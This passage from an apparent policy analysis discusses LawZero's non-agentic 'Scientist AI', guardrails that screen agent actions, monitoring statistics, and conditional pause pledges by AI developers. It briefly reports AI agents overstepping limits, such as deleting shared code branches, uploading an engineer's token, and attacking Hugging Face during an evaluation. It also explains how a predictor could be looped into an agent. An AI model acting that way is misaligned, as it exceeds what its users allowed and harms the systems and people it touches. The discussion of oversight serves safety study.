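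Bengio and colleagues write that competition between companies and between countries selects for more autonomous systems, and that only global coordination can solve the problem. They don't claim that a company can switch to a non-agentic design alone and keep up. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if they can get many of the benefits of AI safely. One developer's choice of a non-agentic design therefore matters more if it proves that the design is useful, because that makes an agreement easier for everybody else.

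### How easily someone can reverse the choice

The 2025 paper explains how to turn Scientist AI into an agent. A user asks what an agent would do to reach some goal, does it, includes the result in the next question, and repeats. The design has no memory, but the user supplies it. *Tools want to become agents*, a short forum post, adds that a capable planning tool's best plan may well be to let the tool itself act.

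Such a loop would probably be less dangerous than an ordinary agent in one respect, because the predictor inside it would have no hidden goals if training worked as intended. But it would pursue whatever goal the user gave it. The 2025 paper also warns that asking for plans can bring back the problem of a system seeking power or resources as a step towards another goal. The 2026 safety argument covers none of this, because it excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents that people build on top of the predictor.

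Customers are the people most likely to turn a non-agentic system into an agent, and limiting the number of questions they can ask would do little to stop them. An agent that takes 100 steps and compares 50 possible actions at each step needs only 5,000 answers. A drug company screening a million compounds needs 200 times as many, so a limit high enough for the drug company would also allow the agent.

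A delay would work better. If the developer returned answers once an hour, the drug company could send all its questions together and have the answers in an hour, while the agent would need 100 hours, because each step depends on the last. The customer could try to save time by asking several steps ahead, but with 50 options at each step, looking three steps ahead takes 125,000 questions. However, people who want a quick conversation would go to a competitor.

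Someone who stole the model's weights could undo much more. In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), separate, auditable code outside the predictor handles searching and tool use and decides whether to release an answer. A thief could leave that code out. Only what training put into the model survives theft, which is a good reason to train narrow models. The 2025 paper also suggests training them. A stolen system that knows only about proteins would be of little use for hacking, though it might still be dangerous in biology.

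A company that has built an excellent predictor already owns most of what it needs to build an agent, and its next chief executive may see that as its best asset. A promise in a blog post won't stop that executive from building one. A charter that only an outside body can change would be stronger, and so would a grant that the company must repay if it connects the model to tools without consent. Neither would hold for long if a government decided it needed the agent for defence.

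### Who can afford it

A company that depends on revenue from agents can't choose non-agentic designs for its whole business without expecting to fall behind. It would probably reverse the decision when it ran short of money, and by then it would have a capable predictive model and a strong incentive to give it tools.

A company that sells agents can easily use a non-agentic design for one product. Hospitals, insurers and courts already require a person to sign off on decisions, so they lose little if the system only advises, and they may pay more for probabilities they can rely on. That product becomes safer, but the company's agents are as risky as before, so this does little to prevent a disaster they could cause.

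A laboratory funded by grants loses no agent sales by choosing a non-agentic design. But it also has no dangerous agent to give up, which limits how much its choice can reduce risk. In the earlier example of five developers, adding a sixth with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe raises the total risk from 41.0% to 41.5%. A new non-agentic laboratory reduces the total risk only if it changes what the other five do, by giving them something to copy, a check on their agents, or a reason to accept limits.

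A state can fund a non-agentic design for years without a profit and buy the results for its own hospitals and universities. But a state that fears a rival's agents will want agents of its own, especially to defend networks, where an attack may take minutes. Countries that aren't leading the race give up the least by choosing a non-agentic design. Canada and Germany, which now fund LawZero, are in this position because they have none of the leading AI companies.

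### LawZero's resources

LawZero started in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) gives the sum as $40 million, probably in Canadian dollars. The backers included the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. The Gates Foundation added a grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms in August 2025, and the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources in July 2026. By then LawZero had about 30 employees.

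If the money lasted eighteen months from June 2025, it would have run out in about December 2026. In September, Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, or roughly US$220 million (LawZero, 2026). Canada would contribute C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and build its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two local companies, Hypertec and 5C.

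BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that Bengio's group chose to be a nonprofit to keep market and government pressures from compromising safety. Governments will now supply most of its funds, and the ministers who announced the funding spoke of "sovereign AI capacity" and "technological sovereignty" as well as safety. A minister who wants a national champion may one day ask why LawZero's AI can't do what American agents do.

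The sum is small by the standards of a frontier developer. The whole commitment is about twice the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic set aside for Project Glasswing alone. Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional people, over three times LawZero's entire staff, to safety work during its six-week delay.

Bengio said at the launch that the aim was to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. The new money could pay for a convincing demonstration, but probably not for a system that keeps up with the leading ones.

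LawZero's main publications so far are theoretical. The 2026 paper lists what the step that separates claims from facts must do, but gives no finished algorithm for it. Some experiments have also appeared, including one on whether language models can detect noise that researchers add to their internal activity, an ability that might let a model tell that it is in training. To persuade a rival, LawZero would have to show that a Scientist AI of moderate size forecasts or designs experiments about as well as an ordinary model that used the same computing power.

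### Signs that a non-agentic design is becoming an agent

A non-agentic design is more likely to fail through a series of useful additions than through one decision. The developer first lets the system search the web, because its answers go out of date. Then the system saves notes between sessions so that users needn't repeat themselves, runs code to check its calculations, and finally carries out a recommendation when the user clicks "approve". Each addition helps customers, but together they give the system the memory and the power to act that the design left out.

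In LawZero's plan, only the predictor is non-agentic, and the code around it may use tools and take predicted consequences into account. This is a reasonable way to build a useful system if people can inspect the code. But a company could still call its product non-agentic because of the predictor inside it, even if the whole product books flights and edits databases. Outsiders should call a product non-agentic only if the whole product is.

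An evaluator could measure how many actions the system takes between human decisions, and whether that number grows. The time people spend on each approval is an equally useful measure. If users accept 99% of recommendations within two seconds, they are no longer making the decisions, which Gwern expected to happen as people came to trust their tools.

Feedback from customers is harder to spot. The 2026 paper forbids choosing between versions of the predictor based on what happened after release. A company that tests two versions on the public and keeps the one people come back to breaks this rule, even if it never uses reinforcement learning. Over many rounds, the company would select for answers that please or influence people, even though the system still had no tools or memory.

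## What a non-agentic system can do about rivals' agents

If other developers deploy agents anyway, a non-agentic system can still reduce the danger by checking agents' actions before they happen, speeding up safety research, strengthening defences, or producing forecasts that governments and rivals believe. How much it helps depends mostly on what people other than its builder do with it. Only strengthening defences requires nothing from the rivals, though someone still has to install the repairs.

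In the five-developer example, a new non-agentic laboratory added half a percentage point to the total risk. To offset that, its work would need to lower one other developer's risk from 10% to about 9.1%. That reduction would be easy to achieve but wouldn't make the world much safer.

### How a guardrail works

A *guardrail* is a separate system that estimates the harm of an agent's proposed action and blocks it above a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to install a software patch. Suppose that agent looks after a hospital's computers. With invented numbers, the check would go like this:

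1. The agent proposes installing the patch on every server tonight, but does not do it yet. In the design that *OSGuard* (2026) describes for agents that operate computers, the guardrail receives the user's original instruction, the current state of the screen and the proposed action.
2. The guardrail works out what would count as harm. The hospital's rule is that the agent must not disrupt patient care. That certainly forbids taking patient records offline, and may also forbid slowing down the appointment system.
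3. It estimates the probability of harm, which is 2% if the agent installs the patch and 0.1% if it does nothing.
4. It compares the two. The odds of harm (the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) are about 20 times higher with the patch. The hospital has set the limit at five times, so the guardrail blocks the action.
5. The agent receives a short explanation and tries again. It proposes patching one test server first, which carries a 0.3% risk. The odds are now three times those of doing nothing, and the action goes ahead.

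The second step matters when a rule is vague. In their 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues have the guardrail estimate the chance that an action violates *at least one* plausible reading of the rule. If a strict reading has a 30% chance of being right and the action certainly violates it, averaging over readings would put the risk at 30%, while Bengio's method puts it at 100%. This caution is deliberate and will block more legitimate work.

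The rule that compares an action's risk with the risk of doing nothing comes from the 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues. It helps when doing nothing is dangerous. If a hospital under attack has a 20% chance of losing its records, the rule allows a defensive step that lowers the chance to 15%, whereas a flat 1% limit would block it. But the rule would also allow an action that raised the chance from 20% to 25%, because the odds go up by only a third. A hospital would probably want a second limit on how many percentage points an action can add.

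A threshold also works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the actions rated at 2% cause harm. *ProbGuard* (2026) addresses this problem for text, using 3,000 harmful examples to train a model that estimates the risk of what a chatbot is writing. Actions are probably harder to rate than text, because the harm a patch does depends on the hospital as well as the patch.

### Who installs it matters more than how accurate it is

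If a guardrail monitors a share *c* of all agents (its *coverage*) and misses a share *m* of their harmful actions, it prevents a share *c*(1 − *m*) of the harm. The remaining risk is 1 − *c*(1 − *m*) of the original.

| Coverage | Perfect guardrail | Misses 5% | Misses 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 71.5% | 76% |
| 60% | 40% | 43% | 52% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 28% |

A guardrail that covers 60% of agents and misses 5% of harmful actions leaves 43% of the risk, and a perfect guardrail with the same coverage still leaves 40%. One that misses 20% but covers 90% of agents leaves 28%. The share of risk removed is coverage multiplied by the catch rate (1 − *m*), so an extra percentage point helps more when it goes to whichever is lower. Guardrails already catch most harmful actions in tests, so for now coverage is almost certainly the lower of the two.

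The formula assumes that harm is spread evenly over agents and that the developers who install guardrails were no more careful than others to begin with. Both assumptions are doubtful. If careful developers run 60% of the agents but cause only 30% of the harm, a guardrail that misses 5% leaves 71.5% of the risk. If instead the agents inside a few leading laboratories are 5% of all agents but account for half of the harm, putting the same guardrail on only those agents leaves 52.5% of the risk. So *c* is best read as the share of the harm that guarded agents would have caused without guardrails.

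It also assumes that a blocked harm doesn't happen some other way. That is reasonable for accidents, but not for crime, because a criminal can go to a provider that has no guardrail. If two thirds of the crimes that the guardrail stops happen elsewhere, 60% coverage with a 5% miss rate leaves 81% of the criminal harm.

In the five-developer example, suppose three developers install a guardrail that catches 95% of catastrophes. The total risk falls from 41.0% to 20.2%. Making the guardrail perfect would lower it only to 19%, because that much comes from the two developers that haven't installed it. (The fall is to about half of the original risk, and not to 43%, because the formula counts the expected number of disasters, and the chance of at least one falls more slowly.)

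### What guardrails have caught so far

Nobody has yet published a test of Scientist AI as a guardrail. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The evidence on guardrails comes from companies that use ordinary language models to check their own agents.

The best documented example is "auto mode" in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that a separate model checks each action beforehand for things like mass deletion of files or theft of data. Safe actions go ahead, and the agent has to find another way to do the risky ones. Anthropic says the incidents that led it to build this included its agents deleting branches of shared code after misreading an instruction, and one agent uploading an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster.

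Anthropic tested the system on ordinary work, on 52 real cases in which an agent had done more than its user wanted, and on 1,000 staged attempts to send private data out. The check has two stages, and the second reviews what the first one flags. The blog gu-log (2026) reproduces the results:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
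| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 staged data thefts: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more than twice as many harmful actions through. The 17% is the most relevant figure because it comes from real cases, but there were only 52 of them, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Anthropic later compared auto mode with human testers by replacing one of the usual permission requests in a working session with a clearly dangerous command. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell with repetition, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

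Testers stopped only six commands that auto mode had let through, so requiring both approvals would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. This undermines the common assumption that having a person approve every step is safer. But Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product, and the testers may have been less careful than people whose own files were at stake.

None of this tests a non-agentic design. Backslash Security, a security company, notes that auto mode amounts to one AI model guarding another, and asks whether people should trust that. Two models trained on similar data may misjudge the same situations. The argument for using Scientist AI as a guardrail is that a predictor trained differently would make different mistakes and have no goals of its own to bias its estimates. That is plausible, but LawZero still has to show that its system catches harmful actions that a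 model like Anthropic's misses, without blocking more legitimate work.

### Why a rival would install one

A rival may install a guardrail for selfish reasons. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI. If an insurer charged a company $10 million a year to cover its agents, but only $4 million with a guardrail that costs $3 million a year to run, the company would save $3 million a year by installing it, whatever its competitors did. Companies would have a similar incentive if courts made them pay for harm that a guardrail would have prevented.

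Customers are another reason. An AI researcher at KPMG Canada told Patriquin that companies' trust in AI is falling further behind their use of it. LawZero's immediate goal is a tool that attaches to other companies' existing models, so a bank could use it as a guardrail around an agent it rents from a developer with no interest in safety. A country could make guardrails compulsory, but its law would reach only developers and customers in that country.

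These incentives are strongest for ordinary losses, such as a deleted database, and weakest for catastrophes. An insurer doesn't pay for harm beyond the limit of its policy, so it has little reason to care whether the guardrail can recognise a disaster that would far exceed that limit. Customers also can't protect anyone from agents that a developer runs inside its own laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were OpenAI's and were taking part in an evaluation.

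A developer therefore has to guard its internal agents itself. According to AiNews, OpenAI's monitoring, which then used its GPT-5.4 model, covered more than 99.9% of the company's internal agent activity. But the system reviewed actions after they had happened, and blocking them in real time was still only a plan. A later review can stop an agent from repeating a harmful action, but it can't undo the first one.

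### What stops a rival from installing one

Guardrails cost money to run. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, has a 20% computing overhead. A guardrail that has to finish before each action also slows the agent down, and a company in a close race may not accept that delay on its most important work.

Blocking legitimate actions may be a bigger obstacle. At a rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 actions to finish a task has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. At the 8.5% rate of the first stage alone, the chance is 83% after only 20 actions.

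Most blocks will also be mistakes if harmful actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, then among a million actions, a guardrail with Anthropic's error rates would catch 83 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly block about 4,000 others, so only one block in fifty would be right. Users who notice this will start to ignore the guardrail or switch it off.

An earlier Claude Code safeguard asked for permission so often that it disrupted work, and many developers turned off every safety check, The Decoder reports. A more permissive guardrail can therefore do more good if fewer users turn it off. The strict first stage would catch 47% of overeager actions overall if half of users switched it off, while the two-stage version would catch 75% if 90% of users left it on.

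Default settings matter for the same reason. Anthropic has made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. Hyrax notes that the mode is still optional for large companies on the Enterprise plan and for developers who use Claude through Anthropic's interface or the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google. These customers may have good safeguards of their own, but their agents probably also have access to more important systems.

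### Faster safety research

A non-agentic system could help people solve safety problems sooner by suggesting hypotheses and choosing informative experiments. LawZero expects its system to do this in several fields, including AI safety. Bengio and colleagues want to use it to find out whether anyone can build a reliably safe superintelligent agent, and if so how. Even a negative answer could be useful, since a convincing proof would give every developer a reason to stop.

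A non-agentic system's results can change rivals' agents only if rivals use them, but that doesn't require a prior agreement. A cheap method for making agents more honest would spread because it also makes them more useful, but one that makes agents slower or less profitable would need a law or an agreement to spread.

Safety research can also change a race without changing anybody's intentions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, with a hazard of 0.15, raising the speed of safety work from 0.5 to 0.8 times that of a racing firm would leave pacing as the only equilibrium. Nobody knows whether a non-agentic system could speed up safety work that much, and LawZero has not published an experiment testing this.

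The main objection is that the same help also speeds up rivals' work on capability. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is 12 months away, and a new research tool makes safety work 50% faster and capability work 30% faster. Researchers then do 13.8 months' worth of safety work in the 9.2 months before the dangerous level arrives, which is more than the 12 they would have done without the tool. If the two speed-ups are swapped, they do only 10.4 months' worth in 8 months, and the tool does harm. In the CBS News interview *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio said that even the safety researchers inside AI companies are in some ways contributing to the race.

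The builder can help safety research more than it helps rivals by giving the tool only to safety researchers and publishing their findings. Rivals could still use some of the findings to build stronger systems, but they would not have the tool. Rivals already have agents that write and run code, so a system that only gives advice would speed them up less than it would a university group without such agents. The risk of speeding up rivals is greater if the non-agentic system turns out to be much better than agents at choosing experiments, which is also when it would be most useful for safety.

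### Defence

Defence doesn't require rivals' cooperation. Repairing a software flaw protects a hospital from any attacker who would exploit it, including agents whose makers have no connection to LawZero. Software maintainers still have to install the repair, and health authorities have to test and stockpile medicines, but both already want protection.

A predictor could rank pieces of code by how likely they are to contain a serious flaw. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, 20 of which are flawed, and the maintainers have time to inspect 200. They would find fewer than one flaw on average by picking at random, but 15 if the predictor placed 15 of the flawed functions in its top 200. A predictor could also rank possible drugs against a new virus, and people would run the trials. Trials take months, so the hours a scientist spends considering the advice would add little delay.

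There is good evidence that AI helps defenders, but most of it comes from agents. The organisations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Mythos, and OpenAI's agents found the flaws that the company repaired in September. The strongest example from a system that pursues no goals is protein structure prediction. A non-agentic system for finding software flaws would have to compete with agents that can test their guesses by running the code.

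Attackers need only one opening, so defence has to be nearly complete. If maintainers fix 90% of the flaws in a system, an attacker who independently finds ten of them has a 65% chance that at least one is still open. If they fix 99%, the chance is 9.6%. Most of the reduction in risk comes from the last few repairs, which are often in old equipment that nobody looks after. Some defensive knowledge can also help attackers. Bengio and colleagues list weapons design among the possible misuses of Scientist AI, which is why they want a second copy of the system to check its answers.

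The other difficulty is that once an attack is under way, advice arrives too late if a person has to read it first. The hospital could connect the predictor to a simple program that disconnects a machine when the estimated chance of a break-in passes a limit. People can inspect this program in advance, but it gives the whole system a small power to act.

Bengio and colleagues concede that this may not be enough. They write that defending humanity against a rogue system may require a safe *agentic* superintelligence, because treaties and regulations can reduce the danger but not remove it. They plan to use the non-agentic system partly to find out how to build such a superintelligence.

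### Forecasts that governments and rivals believe

Companies have an obvious interest in warning about their competitors and in saying their own models are safe. A predictor with no stake in the outcome might be more convincing, particularly if it showed the reasons for its estimates. Its builder would have to persuade governments or rivals to act on the forecast, but would not need a prior agreement with them.

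Changing a rival's beliefs can have the same effect as changing its payoffs. In the payoff example, a developer whose loss from a disaster is 500 should show restraint whatever its rival does. But if it thinks each risk of disaster is half as large as it really is, restraint is the best reply to restraint only when the loss is above 702, so the developer races. A forecast that convinced it of the real risks would make it slow down without a treaty or penalty.

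An honest forecast can also give a state a reason to hurry, by showing that the risk is lower than people feared or by convincing the state that its own system is safer than its rival's. Supporters of this channel have to accept those results too, or the forecasts will lose the credibility that makes them useful.

A non-agentic system builds credibility slowly. People will learn to trust it on ordinary questions if events it rates at 10% happen about one time in ten, but nobody can check its record on catastrophes this way. The closest substitute is a series of forecasts about smaller incidents, such as whether an agent at a leading company will break into an outside system in the next three months.

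Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a government acts on a warning and no disaster follows, critics will say the warning was wrong. The builders could ask the system what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but no one can check the answer once people have acted.

The problem is worse in an assurance game. A published forecast that the rival will almost certainly race makes both sides race, and one that it will almost certainly hold back makes both hold back, so either forecast comes true. Bengio and colleagues recognise the general problem, and their 2026 argument leaves the choice between such forecasts to explicit rules that people can inspect. A rule that prefers the safer outcome seems sensible to people on both sides, but a suspicious rival may see the resulting forecast as an attempt to influence it.

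So far, events have changed opinion more than forecasts have. In Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ afirma que esta tecnología está llegando a un punto de inflexión* (2026), Bengio says the summer's incidents and warnings from people inside the industry have made government action more likely. He compares the moment to the start of the covid-19 pandemic, when governments acted within weeks, though after people had begun to die. Infobae also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because he didn't want the United States to lose its lead over China. A better estimate of the danger from American systems wouldn't address his objection, which was about what China would do.

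### Whether any of this matters in a world of agents

Someone could accept most of what supporters of non-agentic AI claim and still argue that it is irrelevant. On this view, the least careful developer is the least likely to install a guardrail, and may be the one that causes the disaster. Careless developers can also use whatever the predictor contributes to research. When their agents attack, defenders who rely on the predictor will have to wait for a person to read its recommendation.

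The point about careless developers is strongest if only the first to finish matters. In the earlier example of a careful developer and a reckless one, the initial total risk was 15%. A guardrail that catches 95% of catastrophes lowers the total to 10.25% if the careful developer installs it, and to 5.5% if the reckless one does. Getting the reckless developer to install it reduces the risk by twice as much, but is also harder.

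But careful developers' agents are dangerous too. The companies whose agents broke into outside systems in 2026 include OpenAI and Anthropic, which talk about safety more than most developers. If much of the danger comes from companies that would like to avoid it, a guardrail is worth having even if only they install it. And a reckless developer's customers may install one even if the developer won't.

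*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) notes that Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If so, and if the guardrail costs about as much to run, why use the untrusted agent at all? One reason is that the agent can do things a predictor can't, such as work through a long task without a person at each step. Another is that the customer may not control which agents other people build. The paper also argues that the harm of some actions can't be known without carrying them out. A guardrail can refuse such actions or have the agent try them first on an isolated copy of the system, but both slow the work.

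The capability requirement is a more serious problem for LawZero, which can't afford to match the leading models. If its stopgap version adapts the best open-weight model, the guardrail will be about four months behind the best closed models on average. That might be enough to guard most commercial agents, but not the newest ones inside the leading laboratories, where the danger is probably greatest.

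The objection about slowness applies to advice but not to guardrails, which don't wait for a person and so can work at nearly the speed of the agents they check. The objection also applies less to repairs and medicines that are ready before an attack than to decisions made during one.

How much survives when rivals refuse to do anything differs a good deal between the channels:

| Channel | Who has to act | What remains if rivals do nothing |
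|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Whoever runs the agents | Protection where customers install it themselves, but none inside rivals' laboratories |
| Safety research | Developers who could use the findings | Findings that are cheap or profitable enough for rivals to adopt anyway |
| Defence | People who maintain software, and health authorities | Nearly all of the benefit, although rivals' agents are as dangerous as before |
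| Forecasts | Governments, or the rivals | Whatever the builder's own government does in response |

A grant-funded laboratory that expects no cooperation should start with defence and with guardrails that customers can install without asking the developer. LawZero has chosen a guardrail as its first product. LawZero says it is also working on agents built on top of its predictor, which suggests that its researchers don't expect a purely non-agentic system to be enough.

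## Making restraint conditional on what rivals do

A developer that would lose too much by holding back alone can make a *conditional commitment*, a public promise to show restraint if certain rivals do the same, or to keep showing it until they stop. This requires no law, treaty or signature from anyone else, and the developer gives up little if its rivals ignore the offer.

### What a pledge has to settle

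A pledge that rivals can act on has six parts. Suppose an invented company wants its two closest competitors to join it in a pause:

- The trigger. The company will start no large training run after 1 March if both competitors have published the same promise by 15 February. A trigger can also be an event, such as a model failing a test for dangerous abilities.
- The rivals. The company names the two competitors, so nobody can argue later about whether a start-up's training run broke the conditions.
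- What counts as compliance. "Large" means above a stated amount of computing power, and smaller experiments may continue.
- How anyone will know. One outside evaluator reads the logs of computing jobs at all three companies and reports every two weeks.
- The response to a breach. A company that appears to have cheated has seven days to explain itself, and then the others may restart.
- The end. The pause ends on 1 June, or earlier if outside testers have tried and failed to break out of all three companies' training systems.

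The fixed date in the trigger prevents a deadlock. If two companies each promise to slow down "once the other has", both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking the promise. They need either a set date for both to slow down or one company willing to go first for a short trial.

### When a conditional pledge changes what rivals do

In the payoff example, a developer that would lose 350 in a disaster is in an assurance game. It gets 42 if both sides show restraint, −30 if both race, and −33.2 if it shows restraint alone. If both sides choose at the same time, the developer should show restraint only if it thinks the rival is more than 40% likely to do so.

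If the rival can see the developer's choice before making its own, a developer that races can expect −30, because the rival will race too. Holding back first risks losing 3.2 for a chance to gain 72, which is worthwhile if the rival is more than about 4% likely to follow. A conditional pledge provides most of this advantage, and the promise to resume racing further reduces the possible loss. The developer has no reason to break its word, because it prefers restraint if the rival holds back (42 against 37.2) and racing if the rival races.

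If the loss from a disaster is only 100, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma and the same pledge does little. A developer gets 67.2 by racing against a rival that has slowed down, compared with 47 for keeping the promise. The threat to race if the rival races is believable, but it adds nothing because both sides would race anyway.

The threat can still deter cheating if breaches are discovered quickly. As a rough guide, suppose the payoffs arrive evenly over the period of the pledge. A developer whose cheating stays hidden for a share *f* of that time gets 67.2*f* + 20(1 − *f*), which is more than 47 only if *f* is above 57%. But a known end date weakens the threat, because nobody has time to respond to a breach in the final weeks. Both sides can expect cheating then, so each has a reason to cheat slightly earlier, and the same reasoning applies at every earlier point, back to the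 first day. An end date does much less harm in an assurance game, where each side prefers to match the other's restraint even at the end. A developer that isn't sure which game it is in should promise restraint for renewable periods, without naming a last one.

### The pledges companies have made

The oldest of these pledges is a clause in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. It commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

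The idea behind the clause is sound. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, two fully informed teams with maximum enmity run a 42% risk of disaster in one example, whereas a team with no competitor has no reason to cut safety. If the closest pursuer steps aside, the leader can slow down. But under the clause the pursuer must give up its business, and OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival deserved help and how close that rival was to AGI.

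OpenAI never used the clause. *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited it as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. According to Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, OpenAI had published new principles by April 2026 that don't mention stepping aside. They refer instead to working with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. Because that statement doesn't specify a rival or a trigger, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken it.

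Anthropic made a firmer promise in its 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, committing to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them got ahead of its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The promise still depended on rivals, although that wording doesn't mention them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company, points out that every version allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones, and Anthropic would decide whether that condition was met.

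Anthropic used that freedom on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the promise. The company had never announced a pause under the old rule. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that it replaced an automatic stop with more flexible responses. The main justification was a collective action problem, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Risk depends on what all the leading developers do, so a company that slows down alone falls behind without making the world safe. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's prediction that after a lone pause "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

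That prediction assumes that a company that pauses loses its place for good. Nine months later Anthropic delayed pretraining by itself, so it evidently doesn't think every lone pause is pointless. But in February it had given up a rule that rivals could read in advance. A rival in an assurance game needs to predict what Anthropic will do, which is harder when Anthropic holds back at its own discretion than when it has written down when it must.

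Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still makes restraint conditional on rivals, in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors" that was kept in version 3.4 in July. The company no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. This rule is reasonable for a company far in front, which can wait without losing its lead. But the three American leaders are within months of one another and hide their newest models, so each could honestly say it has no significant lead. Fudenberg and Koh describe a pacing pattern in which firms that are level slow down together, but if every company copied a rule that depends on having a lead, level firms would all race.

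### A clause that loosens safeguards

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, to let it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

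The argument for letting a company relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker is that a safeguard prevents less misuse once criminals can get the same help elsewhere. How much less depends on how many of them switch. Suppose five companies receive equal numbers of dangerous requests, and their safeguards block 95%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 60% of them. On average, 14% get through. If the four stricter companies relax their safeguards to just above the weakest company's level, about 40% get through. Relaxing the safeguards does little harm if the criminals had already moved to the weakest company, but nearly triples the number of dangerous requests that get through if they hadn't.

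The clause makes much less sense for a company's own agents. If a rival lets its agents escape, OpenAI's agents are still just as dangerous, so OpenAI has no reason to guard them less carefully.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause, although the weak safeguards on the Chinese model Kimi K3 gave it something close to a reason to. It kept Astra's advanced hacking abilities from the public. This one period of restraint doesn't show that the clause's conditions work, because OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack.

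### Stopping together when one model proves dangerous

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett describe a scheme whose trigger is the discovery of a dangerous model at any company. It has five steps:

1. Developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, limits access to similar ones already on sale, and publishes no related research.
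3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and makes it safer.
5. Work restarts when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Companies could follow the scheme voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to follow it, or have one auditor test all their models. A government could also make the scheme law. Alaga and Schuett favour having a third party notify the companies, partly because competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law.

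Alaga and Schuett's scheme avoids the deadlock in which each company waits for the others to pause first, because one test result starts the pause for everyone. But a company that expects a failed test to stop its training has a reason to test less thoroughly. The pause also affects companies unevenly, since a follower that has nothing similar to the failed model can keep working until it catches up. Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a model must be and how similar another must be, and competitors would probably fight hardest over those two definitions.

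No group of companies has adopted the scheme, but it might have changed the response to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. OpenAI stopped part of its work after its agents did something dangerous during a test. Other companies had no obligation to stop anything, and each decided alone what to do about its own models. Amodei later argued that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to it, which would be a voluntary version of the scheme's third step.

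### Anthropic's offer to slow down together

Anthropic made its clearest conditional pledge in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*. The company said it expected to slow down or pause for a while if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It argued that one company could pause alone immediately, but that this would achieve less because it would change only who is in front and would not start the wider public deliberation that is missing.

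Anthropic acknowledged that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. It also noted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead. A credible pause has to specify what starts it, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic's own pledge specifies none of these, and its wording, "we expect", is weaker than "we will".

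Tech Trenches called Anthropic's conditional pledge one that never has to be kept, because at least one rival will always refuse. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic's report came a few days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares. The Fudan article describes the report as a call on the world's laboratories to slow down, though Anthropic asked only for the option to do so and promised research on how to verify a slowdown. That makes the pledge less dramatic than its critics assumed, and easier to make.

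Nobody has met the condition. OpenAI's pauses that summer and autumn were partial and mostly unverified, and they did not include developers in other countries. In November, Anthropic delayed its own training without waiting for anyone to meet the condition in the June pledge.

### Evaluators who can see inside

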